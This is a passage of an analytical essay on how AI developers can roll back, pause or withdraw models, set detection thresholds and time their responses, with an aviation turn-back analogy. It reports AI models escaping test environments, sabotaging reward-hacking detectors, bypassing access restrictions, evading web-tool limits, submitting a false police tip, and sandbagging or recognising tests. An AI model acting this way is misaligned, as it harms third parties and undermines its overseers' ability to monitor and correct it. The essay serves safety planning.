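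Returning to a checkpoint can't undo the theft of a model's weights, and old checkpoints are worth stealing too. Keeping more of them makes rollback easier but theft harder to prevent. A faulty but very capable model kept for study, for example, is another dangerous file to guard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypting checkpoints among the steps for securing Astra inside the company, but encryption helps only while the keys stay safe.

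Restoring a checkpoint also leaves in place any code the model has written for its developer, which is a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the model tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. A company could restore a clean checkpoint and then check it with a detector that the faulty model had weakened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so this risk is likely to grow. If developers kept a record of which model wrote each piece of code, they would at least know what to review.

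A faulty model can also affect its successors. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy of the original model on those numbers, and that copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

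The effect mostly vanished when the two models started from different base models. But a developer often builds several models on one base, and may use the output of one to train the next. Rolling back the first model would leave the fault in the models trained on its output. The developer would need to identify those models and decide what to do about each one, losing computing work each time.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

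OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, apparently without acting on a computed turn-back point either time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the first pause to a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development* that another reason was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

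Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Forlini reports that smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued.

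OpenAI had already set a threshold for Astra's hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might meet the threshold. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company would slow the model's development, as its framework required. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September.

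Acting on early evidence was a good sign, because a company with a launch to protect could have waited for certainty. But the threshold concerned what Astra could do, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, so the model still met the Critical threshold when OpenAI released it on 3 September. This was a fix forward. Returning to an earlier checkpoint would have made little sense, because the ability was part of what made the model useful.

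OpenAI seems to have decided on the two-week pause after the break-in. It attributes the pause to that incident and doesn't mention any rule that training should stop for a set time after a certain kind of escape.

A threshold built on existing tests might not have caught an earlier problem either. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI described how a model made for long tasks failed during internal use in ways its pre-release tests didn't cover. The company paused staff access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

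In August OpenAI introduced a rule for when its monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Of everything in the episode, this rule is closest to aviation's practice of deciding in advance, because staff don't have to prove that the danger is real before they pause.

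The rule soon had a difficult test on 20 September, when a research model got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error. According to TechSpot's timeline, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

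Execution therefore took nearly nine-tenths of the response time of about 2 hours 48 minutes. A developer that had allowed an hour, half for the alert and half for the decision, would have underestimated the response time by a factor of almost three, even though detection went well. A shutdown time belongs in a threshold only after the developer has measured it in drills, including some in which the automatic system fails.

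OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September. The announcement came hours after the company disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the escape on 20 September. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools.

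OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It planned to check its fixes and run more adversarial tests first, but gave no score that the models or safeguards had to reach. It also doesn't seem to have set a threshold for the pause beforehand. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the return of reinforcement learning and internal use to 23 October, four weeks later. By then OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training.

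Anthropic also paused some advanced training over similar concerns, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2 September 2026). A pause sets a developer back much less than a rollback of the same length, because the developer keeps its completed work and can often use the chips for something else. A pause also gives staff time to look for where a fault began before they choose a checkpoint.

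OpenAI planned a fresh run with improved alignment training rather than resume training the model that had escaped on 20 September. A fresh run costs more than returning to a checkpoint from a few days earlier, but the company doesn't have to work out exactly when the model's behaviour went wrong, provided that the new run doesn't start from a model that already has the fault.

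## What withdrawing a deployed model can and cannot undo

Once the public is using a model, how much a rollback can undo depends on the hazard. If an update has made a chatbot rude, restoring the previous version fixes nearly all of the problem, but it doesn't affect someone who has stolen the model's weights, because they still have their own copy.

### Responses short of withdrawal

Withdrawal is the most drastic of the five kinds of response that O'Brien and colleagues propose for incidents after release. Developers can combine the responses, and each requires preparation. Some of the preparation listed in this table comes from O'Brien and colleagues, and the rest follows from what each response involves.

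| Response | Examples | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Block suspicious accounts, or admit only approved ones | Verified identities and a list of approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | A running count of each account's use |
| Restrict functions | Filter outputs, reset long conversations, stop customers retraining the model | Tested filters and a separate switch for each function |
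| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | Contracts that allow this, and knowledge of what customers do |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power or delete it | A fallback for customers who depend on it |

Blocking one user can be hard because many people reach a model through another company's product. If someone misuses the model through a travel app, the developer may see only the app's account. It then has to cut off all of the app's users or ask the app's maker to identify the person responsible. Identity checks and data-sharing agreements would help, but a developer can't arrange them in the middle of an incident.

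The plan should also specify who may trigger each response. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it. An AI company could give the analyst on duty a similar power, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is a step in that direction. The risk is that a false alarm cuts off millions of customers. It would make sense to let junior staff impose limits that they can lift within minutes, and leave shutdown to more senior staff. Partner companies that hold copies of the weights need to be able to act just as fast.

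O'Brien and colleagues sketch something close to a turn-back point for one hazard. The threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. The company would then call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous model generation until it had fixed the problem.

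Like an aviation plan, the plan has a hazard, a trigger and a refuge. But evidence of a dangerous design comes late, because whoever made the design already has it. The harmless organism is a better trigger because it can appear before anyone has done harm. O'Brien and colleagues add that this hazard may need further thresholds based on the model's ability in fields such as virology, which a company could test before release.

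### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic (too eager to please). The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the main events but gives hardly any clock times, so the hours in this table assume that daytime events happened at midday.

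| When | Event | Hours since release began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Some expert testers find that the model feels slightly off | |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release | 0 |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release | 24 |
| Sunday 27 April | It becomes clear that the model isn't behaving as intended | 72 |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt | 84 |
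| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins the rollback | 96 |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI completes the rollback | 120 |

The response time was about five days, with three for detection, one for the decision and one for execution. The clock times are unknown, so the total could be off by most of a day either way.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it was a quick fix that left the update in place, and OpenAI sensibly rolled the update back as well. If people used ChatGPT at a steady rate, and the release and the rollback each spread evenly over 24 hours, the average user had the update for four days, three of them before the prompt changed. On those assumptions, even a perfect patch on Sunday night could have prevented only a quarter of the exposure.

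OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old version of its model, even though that version was ready. OpenAI says it was keeping the service stable and trying to avoid introducing new problems. A developer that assumed it could switch models instantly would set its thresholds too late.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests had not stopped the release. The update did well on standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, the small group that tried the update liked it. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

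The A/B test was in effect a small staged release, but it failed to reveal the fault while few people were affected because it measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. This liking for flattery had probably also helped to cause the fault, since the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A larger A/B test would presumably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

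The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some worried about the model's tone but didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had done well with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A numerical threshold couldn't have helped, because OpenAI had no measurement to apply it to. A company could still adopt a rule to delay a release when experienced testers raise an unexplained objection. OpenAI later made a similar promise to block launches on such judgements even when the numbers looked good.

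The rollback removed the update, but it's less clear that the earlier version was safe. Ziosi and colleagues describe harmful chats over several months before a 16-year-old's suicide that April, and almost all of them must have taken place before the update. OpenAI was already testing further fixes when it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, so it seems to have treated the old version as a stopgap. The rollback also couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, for example by leaving a job in anger.

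### When users want the old model back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users objected, some because they preferred the older model's warmer style and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, it was replacing an older model with a newer one, not rolling back. But users would probably feel a similar loss if a company withdrew a model for safety reasons. Few people can have grown attached to the April update, which lasted five days, but by August some had been using GPT-4o for over a year.

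People may become more attached to a model that flatters them, so the sycophancy that gives a developer reason to withdraw the model also makes withdrawal more painful for users. If the developer waits for stronger evidence, users may object more to the withdrawal.

A company can agree on a fallback in advance with an emergency service that uses its model, but it can hardly do that with someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely. It could give such users notice and withdraw the model gradually, but there might not be time if the model has a dangerous fault.

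OpenAI could restore GPT-4o only because it had kept the model. Deleting a model, the most final option on O'Brien and colleagues' list, would make it impossible to restore. Developers should probably keep a withdrawn model for a while unless the risk of theft is too great.

### Harm that a rollback can limit

A change in behaviour is the easiest of these hazards to reverse. The developer can restore a sound earlier version as long as it keeps one, so the point of no return (PNR) depends on how much harm the developer will accept before doing so.

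Suppose a company releases an update to everyone at once and will accept two days of exposure per user. If it responds as slowly as OpenAI did, deciding to roll back takes one day. The rollback adds another half-day of exposure on average, since some users get the old version back sooner than others. That leaves half a day to detect the problem, which took OpenAI three days.

When an AI agent acts on someone else's system, the point of no return comes when the action becomes final or somebody relies on it. The developer may not know when that happens.

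Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that a state agency ran one of the databases.

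Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model used a Philadelphia police web form to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it.

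A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control had caught the tip before a detective read it, so the police could still discard it with almost no harm done. If a detective had read it in July, the police might have wasted weeks on it or suspected an innocent person, and the point of no return would have passed long before Anthropic checked its logs.

Rolling back Haiku 4.5 on 19 July wouldn't have removed the tip; somebody still had to tell the police. A response plan for agents therefore needs a record of every outside system they interact with and a way to contact each system's owner.

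Anthropic calls the impact of these cases minimal, which seems fair for the ones it found. But the report doesn't give the number or frequency of incidents, as Rijo points out, so outsiders can't estimate a harm rate from it. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. For this hazard, restricting a function makes more sense than going back to an earlier model, which might do the same things.

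Other actions spread much faster than a form in a spam folder. In an earlier Claude test that Fortune (2026) describes, a software package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner. Taking the package down prevents more installations, but the owners still have to clean the 15 systems. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, and another incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A rollback triggered by those discoveries could not have prevented the harm.

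### Harm that a rollback barely touches

If a model gives someone dangerous knowledge, the point of no return is the moment they receive it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filters that block such text automatically, because a person would be too slow to stop it. Rolling back the model afterwards only prevents it from giving the same answer to other people.

Withdrawing a model may still hinder someone who has already used it to cause harm or prepare to, if they need continuing help. Suppose someone building a weapon needs advice for 60 days as things go wrong. If the company withdraws the model on day 20, they lose the remaining 40 days of advice, although they may find it elsewhere. If the model has already given them complete instructions in one answer, withdrawal doesn't hinder them. A developer could reasonably rely on withdrawal as a backup against continuing help, but needs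 a pre-release gate or a filter to prevent the model from giving complete instructions in one answer.

A user who has gained dangerous knowledge from a model still needs materials, equipment and time to cause harm. If the developer can identify the user and reports them, the police may be able to prevent an attack even after the developer's own point of no return has passed.

A rival or a criminal can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The point of no return approaches gradually in this case, as the copier collects answers. Suppose a useful imitation takes 10 million answers, and the copier has 1,000 accounts that each collect 500 a day. The copier will have enough in 20 days, or in 100 days if the developer caps each account at 100 answers a day.

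Of these hazards, this one is the most like fuel, because the developer can count the answers as they go out. But the developer would have to recognise that the 1,000 accounts belong to one copier, and it could only guess how many answers the copier needs. If it blocks the accounts on day 15 without having set a cap, the copier keeps 7.5 million answers and may settle for a weaker imitation. Withdrawing the original model would then not affect the copy, which may not have the same safeguards.

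For stolen weights, the point of no return comes when the thief has a complete copy, or sooner if part of the model is useful. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out data at one gigabit per second needs about four and a half hours to copy it. If the developer limits data leaving the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the theft takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice.

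After a model is stolen, withdrawing it from the public could make things worse, because people who were using it to defend their systems would lose access while the thief still had it.

### Published weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the point of no return is the first download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because developers can't enforce most of its restrictions on them. Developers have to add any protections before publication, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

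Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and to other developers on 23 October 2026. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That plan left Moonshot at most 12 days to withdraw the model completely.

The earlier example of publishing weights allowed 24 days for detection, decision, execution and margin. If publication fell on the last planned day, a fault in K3.1 Pro would have had to start by 11 October, before the release, to leave that much time. Twelve days might be enough to catch a fault that annoys ordinary users, as sycophancy did, but probably not a misuse that attackers keep secret.

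Moonshot took its main precaution earlier, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It tested the effect by measuring how often models could exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

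The precaution removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but it could still matter for long attacks. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, with no retries, the chance of success would fall from about 61 per cent to 35 per cent. An attacker who can retry would lose much less, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The precaution met that aim, because DeepSeek's model, which attackers already had, scored slightly higher than the version Moonshot released and lower than the uncut version.

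This threshold is reasonable for one company, but it gives weak protection if every company uses it. Whenever one developer publishes a more dangerous model, the others can release models up to that level of danger. Nobody can lower that level again, because copies of the published models remain in circulation.

A published model can also make closed models less safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to find prompts that defeat the filters on a more capable one. Governments and companies then discuss whether to withdraw other models or return them to less capable versions. A developer could therefore reach a rollback threshold because of another company's model, even if its own has not changed.

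### Staged access

A developer can move some of these points later by giving a few chosen users access to a model first, then widening access in stages. With fewer users, residual harm takes longer to reach a given limit. Choosing users the developer can identify and contact also makes it easier to restrict one of them. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, it never reaches the point of no return for publication.

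In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, these organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

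The delay gave defenders about two months before the public could use a similar model, which is useful only if they can repair the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported in November that a critical review of Anthropic's public list had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. The list may omit some repairs, but on these numbers only about 4 per cent of the flaws had a recorded fix. A developer that wants staged access to protect other people's systems should probably tie the next stage to the share of flaws repaired rather than to a date, because most flaws could still be unrepaired when that date arrives.

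OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released broadly despite the model's Critical level of hacking ability. The main stage of the rollout was internal, and Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. After release, OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. It had also trained Astra so that the company could make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

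OpenAI can therefore tighten access for one suspicious user without withdrawing the model from everyone else, but it has to identify that user first. If someone posts a prompt online that gets round the safeguards, many more people could also misuse the model than could have misused Mythos Preview. OpenAI's tests found Astra much harder to trick in this way than its predecessor. For a hazard nobody has thought of, though, limiting access to a short list of known users seems safer than a filter, because it doesn't depend on predicting what they will ask.

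Some faults may appear only after access widens. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company that raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour after a long period of safe use. Agents that used to stop after a few minutes can now run continuously, and people soon use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's record of safe use came from a more limited product. Each time a developer lifts a restriction, it needs to work out the point of no return again, even if the model hasn't changed.

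Staged access also doesn't delay theft, because the weights exist before any customer has access. It may increase the risk of theft if the developer gives partner companies their own copies. And it can't prevent harm during training and testing, which is when the false police tip happened.

Withdrawing a model also does not stop other developers from matching its capabilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If that estimate is right and the trend continued, other models would have reached the same level around November 2026. If the developer of one of those models publishes its weights, anyone whom Anthropic has refused access can download it.

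## Detecting a crossing in time

A turn-back point is useful only if the crew know when they have reached it. They can check their position by satellite navigation and their remaining fuel by gauge at any time, usually with only a small error, and the planner used these same quantities to calculate the point. AI developers have no instrument that measures how close a model is to doing serious harm, so they have to judge it from tests, monitoring and reports from outside the company.

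| Evidence | What it measures | How often | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel gauge and position fix | Fuel left and distance flown | Continuously | Small errors, or a crew that doesn't believe the reading |
| Capability tests | What a model can do at its best | Around a release, or every few months | Too low if testers use poor tools or the model holds back, too high if it cheats |
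| Behaviour tests | What a model tends to do in chosen situations | For each new version | The model may recognise the test, or the dangerous situation may not be in it |
| Monitoring of use | What a model is doing now | Continuously, or in batches afterwards | Misses behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and raises false alarms |
| Outside reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | At no set time | Late and incomplete |

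A careful capability test is slow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a model attempt each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The attempts could finish within a day, but software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

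Behaviour tests can cover far more cases. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but a developer would still need to know how much harm the remaining cases could do.

Monitoring comes closest to a gauge because it can run continuously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring that reviews a model's activity afterwards from measures that block an action before it happens. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

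Outside reports depend on somebody noticing the harm. The police in Philadelphia, for example, had not noticed Claude's false tip when Anthropic found it more than two months later. Monitoring and outside reports mostly detect harm that has begun or is about to begin, so a developer that wants to act earlier has to rely on capability and behaviour tests, which measure danger less directly.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

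*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, compares three quantities on which a company or regulator could set a threshold. The easiest to measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can forecast the amount of computation before training, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need closer attention.

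A threshold on training computation can also miss improvements made after training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Epoch AI notes that around the same time, developers were increasing the computation that models use while answering. The threshold would not count that increase.

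A capability threshold is closer to the danger. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a well-protected system, although the harm also depends on how many people want to do so and how good the defences are. A risk threshold covers these factors too, because it limits the likelihood and severity of the harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model raises the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

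Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds could direct a company's attention to harms to other people. A company could compare hacking and biological risks in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit beforehand would also make it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. The company could choose any safety measure that reduced the risk enough, so a regulator wouldn't need to prescribe methods that might soon be out of date.

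The risks are hard to estimate because there have been few incidents and a general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can list. A company that can't change the risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. People disagree about how much risk to accept, too. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

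"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the latter. This seems right for rollback, since limits on release size and timing don't depend on how likely a fault is.

Risk estimates are still useful for checking that a set of separate thresholds makes sense as a whole. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If a developer allowed 100 in a million for each of ten AI hazards, it could be accepting a total of about 1,000 in a million without having decided to.

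Progress since 2024 has been modest. Ziosi and colleagues cite two 2025 proposals that adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power, but find that such methods are still used comparatively little for frontier AI. Anthropic now publishes regular risk assessments. Its August 2026 report states its main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which may fairly reflect the evidence but would be hard to compare with a numerical limit.

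### How far a model can move between tests

A developer that tests only occasionally has to act before a model reaches the level of concern, because the next test may come too late. METR's main measure, the time horizon, gives an idea of how much earlier. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Over three months it therefore grows about 1.8-fold:

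```
growth between tests = 2^(gap / doubling time) = 2^(3 / 3.6) ≈ 1.8
```

Suppose a developer decides that models able to complete 40-hour tasks need much stronger safeguards. If it tests every three months, it has to act when a model can complete tasks of about 22 hours, because a model that scored 21 hours today could be followed by one at 37 hours just before the next test.

The developer also needs time to run the test, make a decision and carry it out. Adding these to the gap gives the longest likely response time:

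```
trigger = level of concern / 2^(response time / doubling time)
```

The last column of this table allows another month and a half for these steps.

| Time between tests | Growth in that time | Trigger for a 40-hour level of concern | Trigger with testing, decision and execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 25 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 17 hours |
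| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours | 9 hours |

Progress can be less smooth than the formula assumes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If the level of concern had been 10 hours, a developer testing every three months would have set its trigger at 5.6 hours. Opus 4.5 wouldn't have reached the trigger, but Opus 4.6 would already have been past the level of concern.

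Testing only finished models makes such jumps more likely. Testing checkpoints during training as well might have shown the increase before the model left the company. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives another reason to test early, warning that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model would not have reached the trigger at the low end, but would have been at more than six times the level of concern at the high end.

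The rate of AI progress is better known than any model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A pilot in the same situation would know the aircraft's speed fairly well but might be more than twice as far from home as the instruments showed.

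One cause is a shortage of measurements on long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. The error matters less if the developer defines its level of concern on the same test, for instance as twice an earlier model's score, because a mistake in the scale then affects both figures. It matters much more if the concern is what people could do with the model in the real world.

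### Why a hazard may not follow the trend

The 3.6-month figure comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons double about every three months in contest mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Over a three-month gap, the mathematics horizon would double and the self-driving horizon would grow by 11 per cent. A single margin for every hazard would therefore be too narrow for some and far too wide for others.

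Developers improve models in programming and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can easily identify. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Hacking is probably the hazard most likely to follow METR's trend, since an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. Making a pathogen also takes laboratory work, and a tendency to deceive people has no obvious connection with task length.

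Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If dangerous projects are as messy as ordinary research, a trigger based on METR's trend would go off too early.

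But an average can also hide an ability the model already has. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should succeed roughly half the time on tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours. When METR looked at these tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task is in the first third, the model can already do it reliably while its average success rate is still around half.

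Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a hazard has a similar range where difficulty hardly rises, a model could cross that range in one step, and a 1.8-fold margin inside it would give almost no warning.

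A developer could instead estimate a separate trend for each hazard, using tests made for that hazard. This would fit the aviation method better, since planners use different speeds for different failures. But estimating a trend requires several models and a test that stays useful across all of them. Until a developer has these, it could use the fastest plausible doubling time for hazards that do irreversible harm.

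### Tests that give a falsely low result

Every margin in the table depends on the test showing what the model can do. Testers can underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little computing time, a problem known as weak elicitation. In one test cited by METR, which measured how well models operate a computer through its screen, mouse-click errors caused 75 per cent of the failures that the designers examined. A better way of clicking might have raised the scores considerably without any change to the model.

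A threshold should be based on what a determined user could get the model to do after release. Before each full evaluation, METR tries different software setups on a small set of tasks, and it checks that the test's limits didn't hold the model back. This should reduce the risk of underestimating the model, but users have months to find improvements while testers have a week or two.

The model may also deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when told to, but doesn't report that it has done so on its own. A wider margin can correct for a test that underestimates ability by a constant amount, but it helps little against sandbagging, because a model that holds back could get the same score however capable it became.

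Anthropic's report lists similar limits to its own assessment. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Test recognition matters most when assessing behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass a pre-release gate and then misbehave in use. Comparing test results with monitoring after release would help, but by then people are already using the model.

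Some tests have become too easy. METR warns that results above 16 hours on its older set of tasks are unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers the cost of having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current pace, doubling the longest task from 16 to 32 hours would extend the test's useful life by less than four months.

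Once a model completes nearly everything on a test, the developer can no longer use that test to show that the model lacks an ability. The developer could reasonably treat this as a crossing in itself, just as a crew with a broken fuel gauge wouldn't assume that the tanks were full.

### The intervals and margins developers use

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), used to limit both the time and the growth in compute between full assessments. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the 2024 version, commenters describe the limits as six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. One objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a new assessment was due. If those checks were infrequent, the real gap could be longer than six months.

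A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* thought the early-warning level might be at least six times lower in effective compute than the level of concern. If a developer used a sixfold margin and tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that fell just short of the early-warning level at one test would be at about two-thirds of the level of concern by the next. The developer would then have room for another 1.5-fold increase while it prepared its response.

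This is a sensible design because the margin is wider than the gap between tests. Its weakness is that it measures the gap in effective compute, and a sixfold increase might have little effect on one dangerous ability but take another from almost nothing to reliable success.

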